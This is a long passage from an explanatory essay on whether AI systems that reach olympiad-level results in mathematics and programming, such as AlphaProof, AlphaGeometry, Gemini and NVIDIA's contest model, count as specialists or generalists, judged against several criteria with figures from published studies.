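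GLM-5.2, a model from a Chinese developer that had taken no part in this course, did better than both. It averaged 66% of the points on a single attempt, or about 396. Ficek and colleagues switched to GLM-5.2 as the teacher for their final version of Ultra, which reached 59.4%, still below its teacher. GLM-5.2's developers evidently cared about code, since they subtitled their paper on the GLM-5 family "from vibe coding to agentic engineering", so the model's skill at programming contests is not accidental. A general developer may have put in from the start what a specialist team adds at the end of training.

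The NVIDIA team ran its final system during the 2026 IOI, under the contest's limits on time, internet use and submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial, the organizers did not supervise it, and it used up to 760 NVIDIA chips. Much of the score came from the scaffold. The team had compressed the model to get answers faster, and the compressed version averaged only 52.8% on the previous year's problems with one attempt. During the contest, the system generated 200 programs per problem in each of four rounds and 1,000 in the fifth, and used the scores from earlier submissions to guide later ones.

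### How much of the training, and who can check it

Almost every system fails the strict test, so a more useful criterion is how much of the training developers aimed at the field, measured, for example, by the share of data or computing. For AlphaProof, that share is close to 100%, at least after its first stage of training. For Google's gold-medal Gemini, it is above zero and probably far below AlphaProof's. For OpenAI's model, it is also above zero, but outsiders can't say much more.

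The share of training aimed at a domain can mislead, however, because a small amount of well-chosen practice may produce most of the score. A better measure is how much of the score would vanish without that practice, which can be calculated from the figures in Ficek and colleagues. Of Nano's 291 points, 161 (55%) came from the contest course. Of the 304 points Ultra scored after the first version of the course, only about 31 (10%) came from it. Ultra's result on that test is thus mostly evidence about the general model NVIDIA started with. The 10% somewhat understates the contribution of aimed training, though, since NVIDIA had already trained the starting checkpoint with RL on tasks with checkable answers, some of which presumably involved code.

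Nobody has published such a comparison for the olympiad models of 2025. The public Gemini models' scores on the same problems are not a substitute, because those models also ran for less time.

Official grading also doesn't establish whether a system was trained for the domain. Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO confirmed Google's answers but didn't validate its system, processes or underlying model. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026) reports that in 2026 companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and had to submit their answers by a deadline. RedNote said that the organizers banned human intervention during the test. Such rules prevent cheating in the exam but don't restrict how a company prepares its model beforehand. Publishing the weights isn't enough either, because they don't include a list of the training data. Even the NVIDIA team, which plans to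 release its model, can't release all of its training data, since third parties hold rights to some of it.

Google named its theorem-proving data and its hints, which makes its model look more specialized than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be real, since Brown remarked that Google's approach was a bit different, but part may be that Google disclosed more. Readers who treat silence as a sign of generality reward companies for disclosing less, so it seems sensible to assume by default that a leading model was trained heavily on mathematics and code.

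AlphaProof is a specialist on either version of the test. Its test-time RL makes it about as specialized as a system can be, since each copy trains for a single problem.

Reasoning models fail the strict version for milestones in mathematics and programming. On the graded version, the two gold-medal models of 2025 probably belong nearer the generalist end, with Google's somewhat closer to the middle. This judgment relies on the companies' descriptions of their own work, and extensive undisclosed training on olympiad proofs would overturn it. Reasoning models can pass even the strict version in fields that their developers did not target, but results in those fields rarely make headlines.

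AlphaEvolve meets this criterion for most of its milestones. It relies on Gemini models that nobody retrained for matrix multiplication or for scheduling Google's computers. Those models write code well, presumably because Google trained them to, so meeting the criterion is less impressive when the milestone is itself a programming achievement. The work users do for each problem doesn't change the models' weights, so it doesn't count as training here.

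## The criterion of taking problems as people pose them

An account of a system's training leaves out the work people do to prepare problems for it. Google DeepMind's olympiad entries of 2024 and 2025 differ sharply in this respect, as Luong and Lockhart themselves pointed out. In 2024, experts had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and translate the proofs back. In 2025, Gemini worked "end-to-end in natural language" from the official problem descriptions. Willison found the later result much more impressive, partly because nobody had to translate the problems.

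By this criterion, a generalist takes a problem in the words people use to pose it. One argument for the criterion is that when someone translates a problem into Lean for a system, some of the credit for the system's score belongs to the translator. The translator has to understand the problem, settle its ambiguities and choose how to represent everything it mentions, which is part of what an exam tests.

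Another argument, which seems stronger, is that a system that needs a translator can attempt only the problems that someone has had the time and skill to translate, and only those that the formal language can express. Terence Tao described the 2024 result in similar terms, writing that IMO problems "that can be readily formalized" had come within reach, though with human help on the formalization. Most work doesn't come in a form that is easy to formalize. For example, a client describes a legal dispute in an email that omits half the facts, and the lawyer spends much of their time working out what the question is. Even in mathematics, the need for a translator limits what a tool can do. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quotes Tao's expectation that mathematicians will soon be able to work on thousands of problems at once, which they could hardly do if an expert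 had to prepare each one by hand.

### The 2024 run

Google DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed all its settings before the olympiad released its problems. It had also arranged for two independent judges to mark the solutions by the official rules: Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected that year's problems.

As soon as the problems came out, experts began translating the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of the five asked for an answer as well as a proof, as in "find all functions such that...". For these, the experts left the answer blank for the system to fill in.

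The public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python programs, then proposed 500 answers to each of these four problems, and the correct answer was among them every time. AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

Finally, AlphaProof attempted full proofs. After two to three days of further training on each problem, it proved problems 1, 2 and 6. Problem 6 was the hardest of the contest, and only five human contestants solved it. Lean checked the proofs, and Gowers and Myers gave all three full marks. AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4, the geometry problem, within 19 seconds of receiving its formal version, according to Google DeepMind. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5.

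The judges had approved human translation beforehand. They told the team they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve the formal statements, and cared less about whether it could translate the problems under exam conditions. Hubert and colleagues add that human contestants may also get the problems translated into their native languages.

Problem 5 shows the limits of that analogy. As vEnhance, a blogger who helped mark it, recounts, a snail called Turbo starts in the top row of a grid with 2024 rows and 2023 columns. He must reach the bottom row while avoiding monsters whose positions he learns only by bumping into them, and the contestant must find how many attempts he needs to be sure of success. A child can follow the story, but a Lean translator has to define a strategy as a rule that picks Turbo's next move from everything he has learned so far. The experts tried and failed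 to state the problem in Lean on the first day, though translating it into Korean would take no more than a day.

### From English into Lean

A shorter problem shows what the translator decides. Myers (2025), in *Suggested formalization conventions*, proposed rules for stating olympiad problems in Lean, and the example under discussion was Fermat's Last Theorem, labeled as problem 6 of an olympiad held in 1637. In English, the problem might read: "Find all positive integers *n* for which there are positive integers *x*, *y* and *z* with *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ*." One way to write it in Lean is:

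```
def solutions : Set ℕ := sorry

theorem fermat : ∀ n : ℕ, n ∈ solutions ↔
    0 < n ∧ ∃ x y z : ℕ,
      0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧ x ^ n + y ^ n = z ^ n := by
  sorry
```

Lean marks a gap with the word `sorry`. The solver must fill the first gap with the answer and the second with a proof. The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, ∃ means "there exist", ∧ means "and", and ↔ means "exactly when". So the theorem states that a number belongs to the set of solutions exactly when it has the property in the English question.

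In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so the translator has to add that each number is positive and notice where omitting this would change the problem. If the translator omits the condition for *x*, *y* and *z*, then *x* = 0 and *y* = *z* satisfy the equation for every positive *n*, and a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove becomes an exercise with a one-line proof and a different answer. Omitting it for *n* does no harm, because at *n* = 0 the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.

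The translator also has to decide what counts as an answer. A human examiner expects "1 and 2", but Lean would also accept the set of all *n* with the property in the question, which would make the theorem true by definition. No formal rule easily excludes such answers, so in Myers's scheme a person still inspects the proposed answer. A translator who knew the solution could instead write {1, 2} in the first gap, but that would turn a "find" problem into an easier "prove" problem.

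Experienced people make small mistakes when formalizing problems. Myers found that a public Lean version of a problem from the 2020 olympiad left out two conditions, though neither omission changed the problem in substance. Hubert and colleagues had to correct miniF2F, a standard set of formal problems, because some of its statements were false and others had contradictory assumptions. Contradictory assumptions are worse for comparing scores, because anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover can get credit without solving the intended problem.

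Translators can also help a system unintentionally. Myers says that people who formalize a solution often adjust the statement of the problem to suit it. Marcelo Fornet, another participant in the discussion, warned that replacing a specific number in a problem with a general one could be a big hint. Myers would therefore prefer all systems in a given year to work from one independent Lean version, written by conventions agreed on beforehand. In 2024, the company that built the solver also organized the translation. Nothing suggests that the experts slipped in any hints, but a common version would remove that doubt.

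### How much the translators contributed

The fine-tuned Gemini that Google DeepMind used to translate AlphaProof's training problems could have done some of the translators' work. The team first trained it on about 2,500 problems that experts had formalized by hand, and for about 50 of them the experts also wrote out their reasoning. The team then had it practice translating problems with known translations. A small version of AlphaProof tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the expert's, and the team added those it proved equivalent to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

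Before the contest, a panel of about three Lean experts checked the model's translations of 50 representative IMO problems. The model submitted one translation per problem, after automatic checks that included majority voting among several drafts. It translated 60% of the problems correctly overall, with 81.3% in algebra, 76.9% in number theory and 33.3% in combinatorics. It also translated 64% of 50 Putnam problems correctly.

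AlphaProof's best score on past IMO problems, 58.3%, was on problems that people had translated into formal statements by hand. With an automatic translator, the score would fall to roughly 43%, estimated by multiplying AlphaProof's success rate in each subject by the translator's rate in that subject. That drop of about 15 percentage points is similar to what AlphaProof gained by training for days on individual problems. The real drop might be smaller, since problems that are hard to translate are often also hard to prove, and a team could try several translations.

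AlphaProof might have lost no points at the 2024 contest if the problems had been translated automatically. While the experts worked, the team ran its automatic translator on the same problems as a side experiment, and it correctly formalized problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof went on to prove. The experts' hardest work was on problem 5, which earned no points. So the 2024 score probably depended less on the human translators than the phrase "experts translated the problems" suggests.

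The 60% figure makes it easy to overlook that experts were still needed to judge which translations were right. A mistranslated problem does little harm in training, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove it, but in an exam a correct proof of the wrong statement is worth nothing, and Lean can't detect the mistranslation. Without experts, the 2024 system might still have proved all three problems, and perhaps also a mistranslated version of a fourth that it would have wrongly counted as solved.

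In geometry, the formal language also sets a limit. AlphaGeometry 2 has its own language, and its developers split the 45 geometry problems from the olympiads of 2000 to 2024 into 50 tasks. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the system solved 42 of them. Six of the eight failures were problems that the language couldn't express, because they involved inequalities or a variable number of points. Gemini translated 33 of the other 44 automatically, so without human translators AlphaGeometry 2 could have solved at most 33 of the 50, or 66% instead of 84%. Its developers thought that more examples and further training would improve the translation. *NL2AGBench* (2026), which tests how well language models translate English problems into AlphaGeometry's language, claims to be the first benchmark for the task, so translation has been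 studied less than solving.

Lean has had similar gaps. By April 2025, Myers had written formal versions of only five of the six problems from each olympiad since 2020, and he was adding definitions, such as a triangle's incenter, to Lean's library so that he could state more of them. He also points out that a set of formal problems is biased towards what the library covers. But he doesn't think it is particularly hard to write formal statements soon after a contest once the library has the right definitions. He says even the Turbo the snail problem is much simpler to state if the translator may define its parts separately instead of putting everything in one theorem.

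### Changing the conditions of the exam

Translation is one of several kinds of help that can change a score. After the 2025 olympiad, Tao argued that people shouldn't think of AI's capability as a single quantity, because the resources and assistance that a tool gets can change what it achieves by several orders of magnitude. He asked readers to imagine changes to the contest for human teams. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the full list in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). The team leader might, for example:

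- give the students several days for each question;
- rewrite the questions in a format that they find easier;
- let them use proof assistants, textbooks or the internet;
- have all six work together on the same problem;
- steer them towards promising approaches;
- submit only the best of their six solutions;
- withdraw the team quietly if nobody has a good solution.

The students would still produce every solution. But Tao thinks a team that couldn't always reach bronze under the normal rules might reliably reach gold under some of these modified rules.

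The 2024 run included at least the first three changes, since AlphaProof had days for each problem, received rewritten questions and worked inside a proof assistant. Time probably mattered more to its score than translation. Under the students' time limit, AlphaProof would presumably have solved none of its three problems on the same hardware, but with automatic translation it might have solved all three. But a laboratory can buy more computing time for any problem, and it can rewrite a problem only if someone knows how. The need for translation is therefore a better guide to which other tasks a system can do.

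The 2025 entries from Google and OpenAI avoided the first two changes. Deep Think's parallel lines of reasoning did give Google's entry something like teamwork, and OpenAI has disclosed little about its own setup. Mowshowitz accepts Tao's points but thinks they matter mainly for comparing one model with another. He argues that nearly any high school student given most of this help would still almost always score zero. He is right that no change of format accounts for five solved problems. But Tao's warning does apply to comparing 28 points with 35, because those two systems took exams that were run differently.

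Outsiders can't fully verify the conditions. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said the organization couldn't validate "whether there was any human involvement", according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*. But this criterion is easier to check than one about training data, because anyone with access to a model can paste in the official text of a problem and see whether the model can solve it.

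### Input, working language and output

Using Lean doesn't by itself make a system a specialist, though people often treat it that way. This confuses three things: whether a person translates the problem, whether the system uses a formal language while it works, and whether it delivers its result in one. A system can have some of these features without the others. They seem linked because AlphaProof's 2024 run had all three and Google's 2025 run had none.

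NuminaMath, a model that won a prize in 2024 for solving competition problems with numerical answers, is a counterexample. Tao described it as fully automated. It used a formal language, writing Python programs that found the answers by brute force, but nobody had translated the problems for it, and its output was a number. Reasoning models that write and run code do much the same. The choice of language may not matter much even for a specialist system. AlphaGeometry 2's developers got similar results whether they trained its language model in their formal language or in natural language.

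By 2025, builders of Lean provers were also borrowing the methods of reasoning models. *Seed-Prover* (2025), from TikTok's owner ByteDance, describes a model that reasons in long chains of thought and writes whole proofs, divided into smaller results called lemmas, whereas AlphaProof searches for one tactic at a time. Lean checks each attempt, and the model revises it using the errors, the lemmas it has already proved and its own summaries of progress. The model proved 78.1% of a set of formalized IMO problems, though the set was different from AlphaProof's. With a separate geometry engine, it proved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO.

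The start-up Harmonic went further in combining the two styles. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that proposes lemmas through informal reasoning, translates them into Lean and searches for formal proofs. The system also solved five of the 2025 problems, at gold-medal level. It moves between informal and formal mathematics itself, which is much of what Google's experts did for AlphaProof in 2024. Harmonic has since opened Aristotle to outside users, and *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) applies it to a well-known olympiad problem about a grasshopper.

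Aristotle and Seed-Prover are still specialists by most standards, since their developers built them to prove theorems. But general models also write Lean, as Gemini did when it produced variants of the contest problems for AlphaProof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), which examines AI-generated proofs, cites Anthropic's general programming tool Claude Code alongside dedicated provers such as Aristotle. Two months before the 2025 olympiad, its organizers invited OpenAI to enter a Lean version of the contest. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Noam Brown says the company declined because it was focusing on general reasoning in natural language. Working without Lean was therefore a choice of research direction, which also suited the contest's ban on tools, and readers can't infer from it whether OpenAI's model could have written Lean.

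Submitting proofs in a formal language such as Lean makes a general model more trustworthy without making it less general. In March 2025, Myers argued that formal proof should be the standard for judging AI provers, because language models often produced convincing arguments with fatal flaws. He asked who would check a ten-thousand-page AI solution to an unsolved problem. In an article that OpenAI published in 2026, Tao similarly worries about polished arguments that hide a weak step, and he recommends Lean as a check.

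Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to compare that statement with the original question. *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites a work whose title includes the warning that verifying a translation made by AI "does not guarantee correct natural language proofs". Comparing the two statements usually takes much less time than reading the proof, but it requires the same skill as translating the problem.

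### The three systems

AlphaProof, as Google ran it in 2024, fails this criterion because experts wrote every statement it received. The failure is narrow, because adding the team's own automatic translator would have let the system take at least three of that year's problems in English and so pass on those.

It would also have been just as specialized as before. Someone could attach a language model to a chess program so that the program accepts positions described in plain English, but it would still only play chess. Passing this criterion is weak evidence of generality, because developers can add the ability to read problems to a narrow system. Failing it is more informative, since the system then can't start work on a new problem without an expert.

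The 2025 reasoning models meet this criterion, since they were given the same olympiad paper as the students and nobody has suggested that a person reworded it for them. The olympiad is an easy test of this ability, though, because a committee and a jury try to give each problem a single clear meaning. A model that handles these problems may still misread a vague request from a customer. Ordinary chatbot use gives better evidence, because people leave out facts and change their minds halfway through.

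AlphaEvolve falls in between, since it accepts a goal in English but also needs an evaluator. Colleagues would understand a mathematician who asked for "a faster way to multiply matrices", but AlphaEvolve needs a person to turn that request into code first. On a strict reading, it fails the criterion for the same reason as AlphaProof, except that the code is in Python rather than Lean. How much this counts against it depends on how much work it takes to write the evaluator.

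## The criterion of no hand-built engine

People can also help a system before it is given a problem, by writing some of its reasoning into software. A symbolic engine for geometry, for example, contains rules its programmers took from geometry, such as the conditions for two triangles to be congruent. By this criterion, a system is a generalist only if it works without such an engine.

Rules that people write for one field don't help a system in another. A rule about congruent triangles is no use for a counting problem or a contract, so a score that rests on such rules partly reflects the programmers' work. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) list four ingredients needed to apply the approach of AlphaGeometry, the predecessor of AlphaGeometry 2, to another field: a program that represents the field's objects and definitions, a generator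 of random starting assumptions, a symbolic engine, and a procedure that traces each conclusion back to the assumptions it needs. They add that building powerful engines for other fields requires deep expertise in those fields.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known case against building in such knowledge in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He observed that general methods that take advantage of ever cheaper computing have, in the long run, beaten methods based on people's understanding of a field. He still thinks so, and says in an article carried by Scientific American that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". His claim is about which methods will win, so it does not address what a win shows, which is what the criterion is meant to judge.

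### How AlphaGeometry works

AlphaGeometry combines a symbolic engine with a small language model, and the two take turns:

1. The engine starts from the problem's assumptions and derives every fact it can.
2. If the statement to be proved is among those facts, the proof is complete.
3. If it isn't, the language model proposes an addition to the diagram, such as a new point.
4. The engine starts again with the larger diagram, and the loop repeats until the engine finds a proof or the system reaches its limit of 16 rounds.

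The engine derives facts in two ways. It applies geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y", and it turns equalities between angles, ratios or distances into linear equations, which it solves together. Suppose it has the equations *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*. The first gives 2*b* = *a* + *c*, and the second gives 2*d* = *a* + *c*, so *b* = *d*. The engine then passes this equality back to the geometric rules and continues until neither method yields new facts.

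Trinh and colleagues illustrate the loop with the school theorem that if two sides of a triangle are equal, so are the angles opposite them. The engine is given a triangle *ABC* with *AB* = *AC* and must show that the angles at *B* and *C* are equal. It fails because the diagram has too little in it. The language model then proposes *D*, the midpoint of *BC*, which splits the triangle into *ABD* and *ACD*. The engine now has three pairs of equal sides: *AB* = *AC* by assumption, *BD* = *DC* because *D* is the midpoint, and *AD*, which belongs to both triangles. The two triangles are therefore congruent, so the angles *ABD* and *ACD* are equal. Since *B*, *D* and *C* lie on one line, these are the original triangle's angles at *B* and *C*.

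The language model contributed one line of the proof, which added a point, and the engine wrote the rest. That line was necessary because the engine can't add points itself, and there are infinitely many to choose from. AlphaGeometry 2 divided the work the same way at the 2024 olympiad. Its language model proposed a single point to create a right angle, and the engine used it to find the similar triangles that the proof needed.

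The engine also produced the language model's training data. The developers generated random diagrams, had the engine derive facts from them, and traced each fact back to the assumptions it needed. If a proof used a point that the fact didn't involve, that point became an example of a useful addition. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which included added points. The model learned only from this data. It has 151 million weights and a vocabulary of 757 tokens, so it would be a specialist even without the engine.

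### What each part contributes

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 olympiad problems from 2000 onwards, all of which its formal language can express. By a rough conversion of human scores, an average gold medalist would solve 25.9 of them. The researchers also ran the engine in three other setups: alone, with GPT-4 proposing the points, and with rules of thumb that people had written for adding points.

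Other researchers have since shown how well a program can do without a neural network. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, describe HAGeo, which pairs a symbolic engine with heuristics for adding points to the diagram. For example, if the midpoint between two points lies on another line or circle in the diagram, HAGeo treats it as a candidate. It selects among the candidates at random and makes up to 4,096 attempts per problem. For comparison, the researchers also ran a version that adds points at random, without the heuristics.

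| Symbolic engine | What proposes the extra points | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | nothing | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry | GPT-4 | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry | hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | its own language model | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | nothing | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | its own language models | 30 |
| HAGeo | nothing | 15 |
| HAGeo | random choice | 25 |
| HAGeo | hand-written heuristics | 28 |

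By AlphaGeometry's figures, the language model was responsible for 11 of the 25 solutions, and hand-written heuristics could have supplied only four of those 11. But random points did just as well with HAGeo's better engine, so the language model seems less important, and adding points at all may have mattered more than choosing them cleverly. The comparison isn't exact, since HAGeo's engine is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can also work with two differently named points that turn out to be the same.

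Heuristics made a bigger difference on a harder set of 409 problems that Duan and colleagues assembled. With 2,048 attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 263 and the random version solved 204. AlphaGeometry solved 177, though they ran it with a much narrower search than its developers had used.

HAGeo is the best example in the criterion's favor. It beat the average gold medalist's score of 25.9 but learned nothing from data, so its score is almost no evidence about AI in other fields. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a forerunner that combined symbolic engines with Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s. It came within four problems of AlphaGeometry without any neural network. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry raised AlphaGeometry's total to 27.

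Removing the engine hurts performance far more than removing the language model. GPT-4 solved none of the 30 problems alone and 15 with the engine, so nearly all of those 15 solutions came from the engine. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that when the system's own language models were asked for complete proofs, most of the individual steps were sound, but the models couldn't finish a proof. OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini also solved none of the full set of 50 problems.

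The developers concluded in February 2025 that tools such as their engine would stay essential until language models became faster and stopped making things up. Five months later, OpenAI's olympiad model solved that year's geometry problem without tools. Readers should therefore note the date of any claim that a task needs an engine.

An engine can also limit what a system achieves. AlphaGeometry 2's engine lacks several advanced techniques, including inversion, which turns some circles into lines. Its developers attribute two of its failures to this. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, a language-model agent that solved 44 of the 50 problems, including both of these. It needed only 13,000 training examples, compared with AlphaGeometry 2's 300 million. But most of the problems it failed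 involve calculations that geometry engines of this type can't express.

### Producing steps and checking them

Lean is also hand-built, and AlphaProof can't work without it. If every piece of hand-written software counted, AlphaProof would fail this criterion as badly as AlphaGeometry. But AlphaGeometry's engine writes the proof, while Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects a finished proof.

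If a human examiner who could say only "valid" or "invalid" replaced AlphaProof's kernel, the system would be impractically slow, but it could in principle find the same proofs. AlphaGeometry would have a list of extra points but nothing to write the argument if the examiner replaced its engine.

A checker still affects the score, since AlphaProof's training relied on Lean's verdicts. However, a verdict of "valid" doesn't suggest how to find the next proof, so the programmers who wrote Lean's kernel didn't supply any of the mathematics, as someone who wrote a rule about triangles did.

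A mistake in an engine that writes proofs can also go unnoticed. Duan and colleagues report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs is wrong, because a step assumes without proof that three points lie on one line. They suspect a programming mistake. In Lean, a faulty program can propose a bad step, but the kernel should reject the proof.

Lean does contain parts that produce steps, though, namely the tactics from which AlphaProof builds its proofs. Some do very little, such as the one that splits "prove *P* and *Q*" into two goals, but others do more, such as `linarith`, which proves linear inequalities. Suppose a proof has established that *x* ≥ 3 and *y* ≥ 2*x*, and the goal is *x* + *y* ≥ 9. AlphaProof only has to write `linarith`. The tactic then looks for a combination of the known inequalities that gives the goal. Three times the first plus the second gives 3*x* + *y* ≥ 9 +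 2*x*, and subtracting 2*x* from both sides gives *x* + *y* ≥ 9. The tactic writes this as a formal proof, which the kernel checks. Finding the right combination is a small piece of mathematical reasoning that people programmed.

Hubert and colleagues mention `linarith` among the tactics that AlphaProof used frequently. Before training the system, they also added to Lean about 100 elementary theorems, a few definitions, and tactics for routine simplifications, such as replacing "the numerator of 3/4" with 3. They describe these additions as general-purpose, and Lean's public library has since accepted many of them. Nothing suggests that they aimed the additions at particular problems, but the additions are still hand-written rules for one field.

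AlphaProof thus relies on hand-built reasoning, but less than AlphaGeometry does. Its network selects every tactic and can introduce its own intermediate claims, while the hand-written parts do the routine work between them. Deciding what counts as routine takes judgment. If `linarith` proved a whole problem in one step, most of the credit would belong to the programmers who wrote it.

AlphaProof's tree search, adapted from AlphaZero's, is also hand-written, but it doesn't count as an engine here because it contains no mathematical facts.

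### When reasoning models call Python

A reasoning model that runs Python or algebra software relies on programs that people wrote. If those programs count as hand-built engines, many results by general models fail this criterion, as AlphaGeometry's do.

Gary Marcus has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he argued that both of Google DeepMind's olympiad systems are examples of this approach. Google DeepMind also calls AlphaGeometry 2 a "neuro-symbolic hybrid". In 2025, Marcus extended the claim to reasoning models in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, which discusses OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4.

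In a Hacker News discussion, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, an anonymous critic reduced Marcus's argument to two premises: language models do better with Python than without it, and Python is symbolic. By that standard, the critic added, the big AI companies had been "winning" for Marcus's side since 2022. Another participant defended Marcus, arguing that leading researchers had consistently dismissed the need for symbolic methods.

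This criterion is about who supplied the reasoning behind a result, which is a separate question from whether neural networks benefit from symbolic software. Marcus may well be right that they do. A Python interpreter contains no theorems about triangles, and when a model writes a program that tries every case, the model devises the method and the interpreter carries it out. The model can also solve a problem without Python, or use Python to calculate mortgage payments in the next conversation. AlphaGeometry's engine, by contrast, runs on every problem and can only do geometry.

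However, it isn't enough that the model chose the tool. Python programs can load libraries that other people wrote, and some of these contain a great deal of mathematics. Duan and colleagues have put HAGeo's code online, so a general model with internet access could download it, translate the 30 geometry problems and report 28 solutions. This would show that the model can find and operate unfamiliar software, which is a valuable and general skill, but HAGeo would still have done the geometry.

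None of this affects OpenAI's gold medal in 2025, because its model had no tools during the exam. That result also counts against the idea that neural networks need a symbolic partner for mathematics at this level. Belle and Marcus still argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that scaling up neural networks won't be enough, citing persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. If they are right, the most general systems of the future will include symbolic parts, and a criterion that excludes every system with such parts would class them as specialists. A better criterion is how much of a result the hand-built part produced.

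### Removing the part

The obvious way to test whether a hand-built part supplies the mathematics is to remove it and see how far the score falls. For a reasoning model, this can be as simple as switching off its tools and giving it the same problems again. The test should cover only parts that produce steps. Removing a checker can also ruin a score, because the system can no longer identify which of its attempts worked, but that doesn't mean the checker supplied the mathematics.

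The losses from removing different parts don't add up to 100%. AlphaGeometry keeps 14 of its 25 solutions without the language model, a loss of 44%, and would presumably solve nothing without the engine. Each part depends on the other, so these figures measure how much the system needs each part and can't be read as shares of the credit. It also helps to try a simple substitute for the missing part, as Duan and colleagues did with random points.

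Removing an engine may not reveal what it contributed during training. AlphaGeometry's language model solved 25 problems after training on the engine's proofs, including millions with no added points, but 21 when trained only on proofs with added points. If a later model learned to write whole arguments by itself from 100 million of the engine's proofs, switching the engine off would not affect its performance, even though every proof it trained on came from rules that people wrote. A reader would then have to judge the model by its training.

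AlphaGeometry and AlphaGeometry 2 clearly fail this criterion. AlphaProof's case is less certain. Its published benchmark scores show how it performs with more computing, but not with fewer tactics, so outsiders can't calculate how much worse it would do without `linarith` and the added theorems. The network could probably learn to spell out many of the same steps, but the proofs would be longer and harder to find. Without AlphaGeometry 2's engine, the two systems' joint score at the 2024 olympiad would have fallen from 28 to 21, because they would have lost the seven points for geometry.

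In its basic form, AlphaEvolve meets the criterion because its evaluator only scores candidate programs. But if the user's starting program already contains a powerful solver for the problem, AlphaEvolve is improving an engine that people built, and they deserve some of the credit for the result. The verdict can therefore differ between AlphaEvolve milestones. The equivalent of removing the engine is to run AlphaEvolve again from a trivial starting program.

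Reasoning models pass this criterion when they work without tools, as OpenAI's did at the 2025 olympiad. Google's gold-medal Gemini probably passes too, since it worked in ordinary language from start to finish and Google has mentioned no engine. When a model does use tools, whether it passes depends on what the software contributed. The model still deserves most of the credit if it used a plain Python interpreter, but little if it used a ready-made geometry prover.

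## The criterion of breadth of performance, whatever is inside

The four criteria so far all depend on how people built, trained or assisted a system, and companies keep much of that private. Under the last criterion, a system is a generalist if it performs well across many kinds of task, regardless of those details.

Anyone with access to a system can apply this test by giving it varied work. The test also fits the reasons most people care about AI. A firm that wants one system to translate its letters and check its contracts gains nothing useful from knowing that the system contains a symbolic engine. Suppose a laboratory connected hundreds of hand-built engines and separately trained networks into one product that could do most office work. The product would fail the tests of shared weights and of no hand-built engine, but calling it a specialist would mislead anyone trying to predict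 its effect on jobs.

Much of the argument for this view comes from the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) divides that debate into a camp that looks at internal processes and one that looks at performance. According to the paper, the strongest statement of the performance view to date comes from Chen and colleagues in *Nature*, who argue that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. They concede that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged, but hold that performance should settle the question.

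### Levels of AGI

The best-known scheme of this kind comes from Google DeepMind. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine earlier definitions of AGI and draws six principles from them. The first is to judge a system by its capabilities, not its processes. Morris and colleagues credit Alan Turing with the idea that what a machine can do is a separate question from whether it can think, and that its abilities are easier to measure and matter more for its effects. By this rule, a system can count as AGI without being conscious or reasoning as humans do.

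The scheme has two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, so a writing program is measured only against adults who are literate and fluent in the language. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. Most of the examples below date from 2023, though later versions of the paper added Gemini and renamed the fourth level.

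| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
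| Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | none yet |

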